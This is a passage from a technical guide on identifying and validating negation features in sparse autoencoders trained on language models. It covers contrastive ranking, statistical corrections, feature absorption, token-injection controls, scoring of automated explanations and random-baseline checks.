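Other work supports the indirect route. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of factual statements in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, found that negation first combines with information about the relation, such as "capital of", then reaches the final position in middle-to-late layers, where it reduces attention to the statement's subject. The study rejects the idea that a late switch simply flips the answer. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, locates negation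 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on facts about the world.

The evidence from GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers, is harder to use. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Their score is a word's log-probability after an affirmative sentence opening minus its log-probability after the negated one, and they count a positive score as a failure. GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals. But a model that handles negation correctly should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which produces a positive score. The failures may therefore show that GPT-2 responds to "not" correctly.

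Removing the heads also had inconsistent effects. It raised the score on the study's own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a separate collection of more natural text. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest the heads may carry a preference for affirmative facts in one case and respond to words like "not" in the other. The study is reasonable evidence that the middle layers matter in GPT-2, but weak evidence that these heads represent negation.

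### Why a model can register "not" and still answer wrongly

Checking whether the model answers a negated question correctly is a bad test of a negation feature, because models often respond strongly to "not" and still give the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity to negation separately. Accuracy is how often the model prefers the correct one of two answers. Sensitivity is how often replacing "indeed" with "not" moves its preference in the correct direction, even if the model still prefers the wrong answer. Llama's accuracy was 95.2% on affirmative prompts and only 50.5% on negated ones, but its sensitivity was 97.4%. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 96.3%, 45.2% and 95.1%.

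For example, suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 units of log-probability after "indeed" and by 1 unit after "not". The odds in favour of "frog" drop from about 403 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. Changing one word has a very large effect, but the model still predicts "frog".

Zhou and colleagues blame attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt negates that word. When they blocked attention at the last token from layer 17 onwards, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. Blocking it from layer 18 raised Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the best layer using the same prompts, so these gains probably slightly overestimate the effect. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

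*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* gives more weight to the explanation that models correct for negation too weakly. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that each model had answered correctly without negation. Each model repeated its original answer to between 37% and 71% of the negated versions. Models did this more often when they had been confident of the original answer, and when that answer was also their preferred alternative.

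The mechanism was still active in the failures. When Gemma 3 12B handled negation successfully, the share of one head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the original prompts to 8.6%. In the failures, it fell from 38.1% to only 17.2%. In a set of cases where the model had always repeated its answer, doubling the selected neurons' response to negation reduced the repetition rate to 58.6%.

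They also trained Gemma 3 12B to exaggerate its own response to negation, especially when it had been confident of the original answer. On five benchmarks not used for training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. This is further evidence that the model already had a usable signal before this training.

It's better to measure how far the model's preference between two answers shifts when "not" replaces a filler word than to check whether its answer is correct. The model may represent negation and still answer wrongly, or it may answer correctly only because it favours that answer with or without "not".

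### Three tokens to test

I recommend measuring every candidate feature's activation at three tokens: the negation cue, the negated word, and the end of the clause. In "I am not happy with the room.", these are "not", "happy" and the full stop. We should expect different features to be active at each.

| Token | What the model can know there | Features to expect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | the cue and the words before it | detectors of "not", negation cues in general, the slot after an auxiliary |
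| "happy" | the cue and the adjective | words under negation, composed sentiment, valence |
| "." | the whole clause | sentiment or topic of the sentence, predictions of what comes next |

The test compares the feature's activation at each token with its activation at the same position in a filler control such as "I am now happy with the room," which has "now" in place of "not." The tokens "happy" and "." are the same in both sentences, so any difference in activation there must come from the earlier context.

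Some sentences need extra care:

- If the tokenizer splits the negated word, use its last piece, because the earlier pieces come before the model has seen the whole word.
- If the tokenizer keeps "unhappy" whole, there are only two places to test.
- In "Happy he was not", the cue comes last, so a zero on "Happy" tells us nothing.
- In a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", the words to test after the cue are "the capital of", since the strongest effects of "not" on other tokens appeared there.

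No single layer is right for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trace of "not" is clear at the negated word by layer 4, but the attention that brings negation to the end of the prompt is around layer 14. Nguyen and colleagues controlled polarity in translation with features from layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, layer 10 of Qwen3.5 9B and layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. If SAEs are available for several layers, it's worth testing at least one early layer and two middle layers before concluding that a model has no feature for negation.

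Activations on the cue, the negated adjective and the end of the clause should be recorded separately. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on "happy" in "I am not happy with the room." and zero on the other seven tokens, and doesn't fire at all in "I am now happy with the room." A labeller who checks it only on "not" will discard it. Its average over the eight tokens is about 0.6, which is easy to overlook beside a feature that fires weakly on everything. Its maximum is 5, but that doesn't show where it fired, and a detector of the word "not" could have the same maximum. A useful record would be "5 on the negated adjective, 0 on the cue, 0 at the end of the clause", together with the layer.

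## Finding candidate features and reading their activations

An SAE has thousands of features, and only a few respond to "not". The usual way to find candidates is contrastive ranking, which involves running the model on negated sentences and on similar sentences without negation, then sorting the features by how much more active they are on the negated ones. A labeller still has to check that the difference holds in new sentences, read examples of each candidate and count its errors.

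### Ranking the features

Start with about a hundred pairs such as "The room is not ready" and "The room is now ready". For each feature $i$, subtract its activation in the control sentence from its activation in the negated one, and average over the $n$ pairs:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ f_i(\text{negated}_j) - f_i(\text{control}_j) \right]$$

The cue, the negated word and the end of the clause each need their own ranking.

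The mean difference favours features with large activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranked features by Cohen's d instead, which is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The researchers took the top 100 features from each SAE, and got similar results with the AUC and with the ratio of how often a feature fires on each kind of text. The measures can also disagree, as these three invented features show:

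| Activation in negated sentences | Activation in control sentences | Mean difference | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2, standard deviation 0.5 | always 0 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 1.00 |
| 15 in a fifth of them, otherwise 0 | always 0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| about 40, standard deviation 8 | about 36, standard deviation 8 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The feature that separates the sentences perfectly has the smallest mean difference. The one that fires strongly in a fifth of the negated sentences may respond to a single construction, and the one that is always active may have little to do with negation. It's worth computing all three measures and looking at any feature that ranks high on any of them.

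A feature's overall importance to the model is a poor guide to whether to examine it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and ranked features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

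The cause is massive activations, very large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, often at the first token. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, and a Top-K SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features. The effect depends on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 recurred, and in Gemma 2 9B, 92% did.

Massive activations can also distort a contrastive ranking that uses each feature's maximum activation over the whole sentence. The first token comes before "not", so a feature's activation there is the same in both sentences of a pair. If that activation is the largest in both sentences, the ranking misses any difference at "not". Comparing activations at matched tokens avoids this.

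Dominant directions in the activations also make it harder to interpret a search that finds no negation feature. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and negation could be represented in that 33%.

### Choosing on one set and measuring on another

The highest-scoring of many candidate features looks better than it is. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 features, none related to negation, and their mean differences vary independently and roughly normally around zero. The largest would still be about four standard errors above zero, but that feature's difference would average zero if measured again on new sentences.

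Choosing the features and measuring them require separate sets of sentences. The second set should also use different predicates. If the first set contains "happy", "ready" and "safe", the second could contain "open", "finished" and "true". A feature that responds only to "not happy" and "not safe" might do well on the first set. New predicates would expose it, but new sentences with the old predicates would not.

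Significance tests need a correction for the number of features tested. Testing all 24,576 at the 1% level would produce about 246 false positives even if none of them were related to negation. A labeller who takes 20 candidates to the second set can use a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 for each, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Someone who wants a long list of features may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives in the list.

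Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for sentiment, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for the small model Pythia 70M. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no connection to the sentiment labels. A classifier trained on both assigns them weights $\beta_i$ and $\tilde\beta_i$, and each feature's score is

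$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so we can estimate how many large positive scores are due to chance by counting the large negative ones. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, Enkhbayar kept the 129 of 512 features that scored at least 0.158. Under the method's rule, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The paper goes too far in concluding that the other 383 features are noise or spurious. A feature may miss the threshold because the data are limited or because another feature carries the same information. The paper also treats the most negative scores as signs of misleading features, although under the method's own assumptions useless features produce some negative scores by chance. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it may have excluded a feature that rarely fires.

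A feature that only detects the word "not" could easily pass a test for association with sentiment. The word is more common in unfavourable reviews, so the association is real, and controlling false discoveries removes only associations that arise by chance. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera instead applies false discovery control to the effects of ablation, using a method that lets the researcher stop collecting data at any point.

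### Reading the whole range and counting errors

A feature may be active on thousands of tokens, and the 20 strongest examples are a tiny and unusual part of them. Dividing the active tokens into four equal groups by strength and taking 20 from each gives a better sample. If the strongest group contains only "not" but the weakest also contains "but" and "however", the label should mention those words too. Even when all 20 examples from a group fit the label, up to 14% of the group could be exceptions, at the 95% confidence level.

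The tokens on which the feature fires can show only how often it fires without negation. To measure how often it fails to fire when negation is present, a labeller has to start from a list of negated sentences and look up the feature's activation in each. Both rates matter, and the mix of negated and non-negated sentences in the test set can hide the first.

For example, suppose a million tokens of ordinary text contain 5,000 negation cues, and a feature fires on 95% of the cues and 0.1% of the other tokens. That makes 4,750 activations on cues and 995 on other tokens, so about 17% of its activations are false. In a test set with equal numbers of cues and other tokens, only about 0.1% would be false.

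How often the feature fails to fire should be measured separately for each cue. If 4,000 of the 5,000 cues are "not", a feature that detects only that word will fire on 80% of the cues, and many people would accept it as a negation feature. Its separate firing rates would be 100% for "not" and zero for "n't", "never", "nobody" and "without".

### A feature that depends on only one token

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has a page for feature 18922 in an SAE for GPT-2 small. The SAE covers the residual stream at the input to layer 0, before any attention or MLP has acted. At that point the vector for token $t$ at position $p$ is just the sum of a token embedding $e_t$ and a position embedding $q_p$, so the feature's activation is

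$$f(t, p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot (e_t + q_p) + b)$$

The activation can't depend on any other word in the sentence. "Not" is the third token in both "I am not happy" and "The word not has three letters", so the feature has the same activation on it in both.

The page gives two automated explanations. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation, "not" is "followed by contrasting information or actions". The feature can't detect what follows "not", so this probably reflects the later text in the examples. GPT-4o mini's explanation, "the word 'not' and its variations, focusing on negation", is closer, but the feature can't distinguish a "not" that negates something from one that doesn't.

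The feature is active on 0.224% of the tokens in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 7,000 out of 3.1 million. A simple check is to count how many of the 3.1 million tokens are spellings of "not". If that count is also near 7,000 and the feature fires on nearly all of them, few of its activations are on other tokens.

Unlike features in later layers, this feature can also be checked exhaustively, because its activation depends only on the token and its position. A table of its activations for all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens at each of the 128 positions would have about 6.4 million entries.

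Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose scores the decoder direction raises most. The top six are spellings of "not" that differ in capitals and in whether a space comes first, with scores from 2.43 down to 1.38. The list continues with "never" (1.25), "nt" (1.13), "neither" (1.11) and "hardly" (1.07). According to the research group EleutherAI, such lists are computed by multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token.

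It would be natural to conclude that the feature makes the model predict "not" or "never" as the next word. But "not" rarely follows "not", and GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Apart from some rescaling before the output, the score of token $t$ is therefore

$$\text{score}(t) = e_t \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction. The list shows which input embeddings point most strongly along $d$. The SAE's training makes $d$ resemble the embeddings of the tokens on which the feature fires, so a detector for "not" will have "not" at the top almost automatically.

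The presence of "never", "neither" and "hardly" shows that GPT-2 gives these words embeddings that partly resemble the one for "not". The feature may not fire on them, because that depends on the encoder and its bias. For example, if the encoder vector equals the decoder direction, the bias is −1.5, and position and rescaling make no difference, the activation on the highest-scoring spelling of "not" would be 2.43 − 1.5 = 0.93. On "never", the encoder would give 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, which ReLU turns into zero.

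Contractions need a separate check because GPT-2 splits "isn't" into "isn" and "'t", and "'t" is not among the ten tokens listed. Until someone has tabulated the activations, the safest label is "the word 'not' in several spellings, perhaps with similar words". The SAE's position already rules out any interpretation that depends on context, including scope, composed sentiment and constructions such as "not X but Y".

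Lists from later layers can have a different meaning. Neuronpedia gives feature 4257, at the input to layer 7 of the same model, almost the same label, "negations or instances of the word 'not'", but the tokens it promotes most include "epad", "orious", "ifications", "eworthy" and "withstanding". Nine of the top ten complete a longer word, such as "Notepad" or "notorious", and the tenth is "necessarily". This list looks like predictions of what follows "not", most of which involve no negation.

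### Automated explanations and their scores

A language model can explain a feature automatically by summarising the examples that activate it. A second model then scores the explanation by using it to predict where the feature fires. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scoring methods that take less compute than simulation, including one that scores a feature's effects rather than its activations.

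A good score may have little to do with the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Passages without the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and passages with it had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the explanation and only counted marks. Given the number of marks used in the passages without the feature, the rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

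The rule had the advantage of being given that number, but a version without it still scored 0.902 against 0.844 on 500 other features. Chen's study shows that a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for an explanation. It doesn't show that comparisons between features are wrong, and Chen didn't find that the language models were counting marks. A useful check is to score the feature with another feature's explanation. In one of Chen's simulation tests, which used passages without these cues, this swap lowered the average correlation from 0.331 to 0.013.

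The choice of negative examples matters even without accidental cues. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that explanations tend to be too broad, and proposed testing them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

An explanation's accuracy score depends on which non-activating sentences are used to test it. For example, a feature that detects only the word "not" might be explained as "negation" and tested on 50 sentences that activate it and 50 that don't. If the second group is random, perhaps 2 of its sentences contain "never" or "nobody". A perfect scorer will wrongly predict activation for those 2 and get 98% right overall. If all 50 contain a negation cue other than "not", the scorer will be wrong on every one and its accuracy will fall to 50%.

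The opposite test is to write new text that fits the feature's explanation and see whether the feature fires on it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because the real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. For a feature labelled "negation", the new text should include sentences that express negation without using "not".

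A yes-or-no score also ignores how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 artificial features with three levels of activation, and compared the correct explanation of each with one that reversed the order of the levels. The yes-or-no and fuzzing methods scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features. A method that compared rough levels of activation did so for 67, and the paper's own method did so for all 80. Yes-or-no and fuzzing scores could therefore fail to distinguish "fires on 'not', more strongly in complaints" from "fires on 'not', more strongly in recipes".

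Even an accurate explanation may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 human-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" described 101 features. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares texts that activate only one feature with texts that activate only a similar one. If an explanation fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5. For a negation feature, the obvious comparisons are the other features near the top of the contrastive ranking.

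The most demanding approach is to search for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* first removed the candidates that responded to a few inserted tokens, which were 45% to 90% of the total depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the rest, a language model proposed what each feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that it should not. None of the 248 passed as a real reasoning feature.

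This is strong evidence against the original labels, but the test is very strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find failures, so a feature that matches its label 98% of the time could still fail. Searching for counterexamples shows how a label goes wrong, but estimating how often that happens requires error rates on ordinary text.

### Why a negation feature may be silent on "not"

SAE training can stop a general negation feature from firing on "not". Suppose the model represents "not" as the sum of two directions at right angles, each with length 1, one for negation and one for the particular word. The SAE could use two features with an activation of 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of 2, or one feature that points along the sum, with an activation and penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct "not" equally well, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.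 The general negation feature then doesn't fire on "not", and fires only on cues that have no feature of their own.

A specific feature can fire in place of a more general one, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call "feature absorption". They found it in every language-model SAE they tested. Their examples concern spelling. One feature in Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words that start with "s", but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that particular word fired instead. When they set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much less likely to give the correct first letter. This effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with s" component from the feature's direction, so the "short" feature had been supplying the first-letter information.

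Those experiments didn't test negation, but negation has the same structure, since every negating "not" is a case of negation. A labeller who ranks features using only "not" would therefore miss a general feature that fires on "nobody" and "without". The labeller could also mistake the "not" feature for a mere word detector, although its decoder direction contains part of the general negation direction.

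A linear classifier trained on the residual stream to recognise negation across many cues can help detect absorption. When the classifier recognises a cue that the candidate feature misses, another feature active there may have absorbed negation if its decoder direction has a positive cosine with the classifier's direction. Chanin and colleagues set the minimum cosine at only 0.025, but also required that ablating the feature have a large effect. In their "short" example, the cosine was 0.12.

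Feature splitting is a milder problem. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a lowercase "l". Negation could similarly split into features for "Not" at the start of a sentence and "not" after a verb, each covering only some cases. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues added features to a classifier one at a time and looked for a jump in accuracy. Repeating the search in a smaller SAE also helps, because absorption was more common in wide and very sparse SAEs. Features in less sparse SAEs missed fewer cases but fired wrongly more often.

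A Top-K SAE can also set a feature to zero because other features have higher scores. Suppose K is 64 and the negation feature's score before selection is 1.8. If the 64th-highest score at that token is 1.7, the feature is active. If the 64th-highest score is 1.9 in a different sentence, the feature is set to zero even though its own score is still 1.8.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. The share of rare features that stayed active fell from 64.5% with K = 32 to 49.7% with K = 128. A larger K lets more features be active, but it also puts many weak features with almost equal scores near the cutoff, so a small change in wording can reorder them. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

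Some of these losses are correct behaviour, because a detector for "not" should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces "not happy" with "unhappy". The study's rare features also fired at least 0.5% of the time, more than twice as often as GPT-2 feature 18922. Still, when a feature unexpectedly doesn't fire, a labeller should compare its pre-selection score with the cutoff.

### Comparing the result with a random baseline

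A large enough set of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder vectors, and a third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance. The third version had an average explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs.

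That version is less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could also reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore move the decoder directions a long way towards something meaningful, and the encoder was trained without this constraint. With a truly random encoder, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7.

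Another of their tests is closer to the search for a negation feature. For concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text, they used the single feature with the largest difference in mean activation as a classifier. In one setting, accuracy was 0.70 for fully trained SAEs and 0.65 for those with random encoders, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Contrastive ranking can thus find a moderately good feature among 73,728 random ones.

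Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE and found similarly interpretable features. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the method used to explain the features. It adds that SAEs may learn features of the text rather than of the model. Korznikov and colleagues criticise current evaluation methods but don't reject SAEs in general. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of SAE tests and found that two shouldn't be used and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

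One way to test a single candidate is to run the same ranking on an SAE of the same size with a random encoder, and require the candidate to beat the best feature found there. A second comparison uses a randomly initialised language model, which still gives "not" its own embedding. An SAE could therefore learn a detector for the word even though the model has learned nothing about language. But nothing makes this model's embeddings of "not", "never" and "hardly" similar, so the resemblance among these words in GPT-2 is better evidence that the model has learned something than a feature firing on "not".

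## Separating the word, negation and syntactic position

A feature can rank high on negated sentences and beat every random baseline while responding only to the word "not" or to its syntactic position. To check for this, a labeller needs sentences in which the word, the position and the negation don't occur together. Seven kinds of control sentence meet this requirement, and twenty examples of each are enough for a first look. The predicates should be neutral words such as "open" and "finished", because sentiment needs a separate test. As before, the labeller records the activation at the cue, the negated word and the end of the clause.

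### Filling the slot with another word

Adding "not" to "He is happy" also makes the sentence longer, moves "happy" one position later and fills the slot between "is" and "happy". "He is now happy" matches "He is not happy" in all three respects, and only a feature that represents the slot should fire on "now".

Suppose a feature's activation averages 4 on "not" and 3 on "now", "also" and "often" in the same slot. If we compared "not" only with an empty slot, we would attribute all 4 units to negation, although 3 of them appear whenever an adverb fills the slot.

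Several fillers are better than one, because each has its own peculiarities. "Indeed" suggests that someone doubted the claim, and "still" suggests that things might have changed. "Hardly", "barely" and "only" are unsuitable because they are close to negation themselves.

*NegNLI-BR* (2026), a Portuguese test of inference, includes a filler control for models' whole internal representations. Inserting a negation that matters to the inference had a stable effect on the representations, distinct from the effects of neutral filler words and irrelevant negations. Filler controls can therefore detect a real difference, but we can't tell from a result for the whole representation whether any single feature encodes that difference.

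### "Not" without a negated clause

The opposite control keeps "not" but removes the negation. The clearest examples mention the word instead of using it, as in "The word not has three letters" or "She typed not into the search box". A feature for the word fires on "not" in these sentences, while a feature for negation or syntactic position should not. The matching filler sentence for the first example is "The word now has three letters".

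Shuffled word lists, such as "green seven not of table", remove the grammar. The labeller should discard any order in which "not" follows an auxiliary, since "is not" looks like the start of a negation even in a shuffled list. If a feature averages 5 on "not" in real sentences and 4.5 in lists, it mostly detects the word. If it averages 0.5 in lists, it depends on context. A value in between is harder to interpret, because a model may treat a stray "not" as a weak sign of negation.

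In "The room is not only clean but quiet", the word "not" appears but the room is clean. Councill, McDonald and Velikovich (2010), in *What's Great and What's Not*, told annotators of product reviews to mark just the adverb "only" as negated in such phrases. These phrases are useful as a control only on tokens after "not", because the text up to "not" is the same as in "The room is not clean" and every feature therefore has the same activation on "not" in both sentences. On the later tokens, a feature for negated words should be active on "clean" in "not very clean" but inactive on it in "not only clean".

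In "Call us whether or not the room is open", the phrase "whether or not the room is open" is short for "whether the room is open or it is not open", so a negation feature could reasonably fire on "not". It shouldn't fire on "open", because nobody has denied that the room is open.

### What token injection found for "reasoning" features

Putting "not" into text without negation is a form of token injection. The most thorough use of token injection is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which tests whether features that are more active on written reasoning represent reasoning or just its typical words, such as "wait" and "therefore". The paper compares worked solutions and explanations with ordinary web text, all cut into 64-token passages. For each combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, it takes the 100 features with the largest difference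 between the two kinds of text.

For each feature, they found the tokens with the highest average activation and inserted a few of them into 500 passages of web text, using eight methods. Some methods put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced existing words with them. Others inserted pairs or triplets of tokens that often occur together. For each method, they calculated Cohen's d between the feature's activation with and without the inserted tokens, and they used the largest of the eight values as the feature's score.

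The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations. The third column converts each threshold into the probability, assuming normal distributions, that a random passage with inserted tokens has a higher activation than a random passage without them.

| Category | Cohen's d | Chance at the lower threshold | Share of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 71% | 23–66% |
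| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 10–55% |

The study's main result, that inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of the candidate features, combines the first three categories, so it includes features for which the tokens made little difference. Choosing the best of eight methods isn't a serious problem, because with 500 passages of each kind, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero.

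The other eight of the study's 22 configurations widen the range. In Gemma 2, only 43% to 56% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens, and at most 8% were in the strongest category. With two other ranking methods on Gemma 3 4B, the share that responded rose to 95% and 96%. How often a feature is a token detector thus depends heavily on the model and on how the researcher selects candidates.

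An effect size also doesn't measure how much of a feature's normal response the tokens reproduce. In one configuration, the average activation was 416.5 on web text, 549.8 after injection and 558.3 on reasoning text, so injection closed 94% of the gap. A few features with very large activations dominate that average. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so injection closed only 36% of the median gap.

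The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples to 248 of the context-dependent features. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation on it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. Paraphrased reasoning counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

One feature responded to "to" in phrases of purpose or necessity. It fired on "To bake the perfect chocolate cake, I need to preheat the oven", but not on a paraphrased account of how to find a rectangle's perimeter. All 248 features failed the test, and so did another 117 in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

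Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One describes a prisoner who plans an escape step by step, which many people would call reasoning. This method suits negation better because people can usually agree on whether a clause is negated.

The researchers also ran a small steering test, amplifying three features while the model answered hard questions. They describe the effects as minimal changes or losses of accuracy. But on one set of science questions, amplifying one feature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. This feature clearly affected the model's output, although a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the feature represents.

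### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

The researchers offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the typical words of reasoning instead of reasoning itself. They describe the model's activity on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a direction for a cue that is always present, such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. Its random values are spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1, and $b$ sets its size.

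They assume that the SAE already has a decoder direction for the cue and for each of the other directions, and ask which activations minimise the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The answer is to shrink every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue keeps $\max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$. The expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

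$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This bound falls very quickly as the number of directions grows.

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, and spread the variation over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other coordinates each have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so only 1.2% of their total squared length remains. If the same variation lay along a single direction, 72% would remain.

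How far this argument applies to negation depends on how the model represents negation. The word "not" is a stable cue, but the phrases it creates, such as "not open" and "not in Asia", vary a great deal. By this argument, an SAE should capture "not" easily but rarely have one feature for all such phrases. However, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found a direction in Gemma 3 12B that is much the same for every negated prompt. This signal is also stable and needs only one direction, so sparsity is no reason to expect an SAE to miss it.

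Even for reasoning, the argument is limited because the variation in real text is uneven, and an SAE can learn separate features for the common forms. The researchers present the theory as motivation for the experiments, not as an account of how SAEs learn.

### Injecting "not" without creating negation

Inserting "not" into "The shop is open" adds the word and also negates the sentence. A feature for the word and a feature for negation should both fire, so firing doesn't distinguish them. A reasoning feature is easier to test this way, because inserting "wait" into a recipe adds the word without turning the recipe into reasoning.

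Random insertion isn't much safer, because it will sometimes put "not" after an auxiliary. Inserting it at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in the configuration the researchers analysed, but this produces "not the shop is open", which a model could treat as a clumsy denial. Massive activations also occur at the start of a passage.

The test must therefore insert "not" where it negates nothing, such as in the quotations and word lists above, and use "now" in the same contexts as the baseline. It also needs sentences that express negation without "not", such as "Nobody has opened the shop" in place of "The shop is not open".

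Cohen's d is a poor measure for these tests when a feature is usually silent. Suppose the feature is always at 0 on the baseline, averages 0.3 on a quoted "not" with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averages 5 on "not" in negated clauses. The pooled standard deviation is only about 0.07, so d is above 4, far beyond the threshold for "token-driven". Yet the quoted word produces only 6% of the normal response. It's more useful to report that percentage:

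$$R = \frac{\text{injected} - \text{baseline}}{\text{negated} - \text{baseline}}$$

An $R$ near 1 means the word is enough to produce the whole response, and an $R$ near 0 means the response depends on context.

### Other negation cues

A feature for negation in general should fire on cues other than "not". Each cue needs a partner of its own that fits the same place without negating anything:

| Negated | Control |
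|---|---|
| She has never locked the door. | She has often locked the door. |
| There is no milk. | There is some milk. |
| He left without a key. | He left with a key. |
| She failed to open the box. | She managed to open the box. |
| The bill is unpaid. | The bill is prepaid. |

A feature for "not" does not fire on any sentence in the table. A feature for the slot after the auxiliary fires on both "never" and "often", which occupy that slot, and on none of the other cues. A negation feature fires on "never", "no" and "without" but not on their partners. Whether it should fire on "failed" and "unpaid" depends on how negation is defined, which the labeller should settle before looking at the results.

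A feature can also fire on different cues because the words resemble one another. In GPT-2, even the input embeddings of "never" and "neither" partly resemble the one for "not". A feature that detects a list of negative words would fire on all the explicit cues in the table and look like a negation feature. Quoting the other cues distinguishes the two, because only the list detector fires on "The word never has five letters".

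### Words inside and outside the scope

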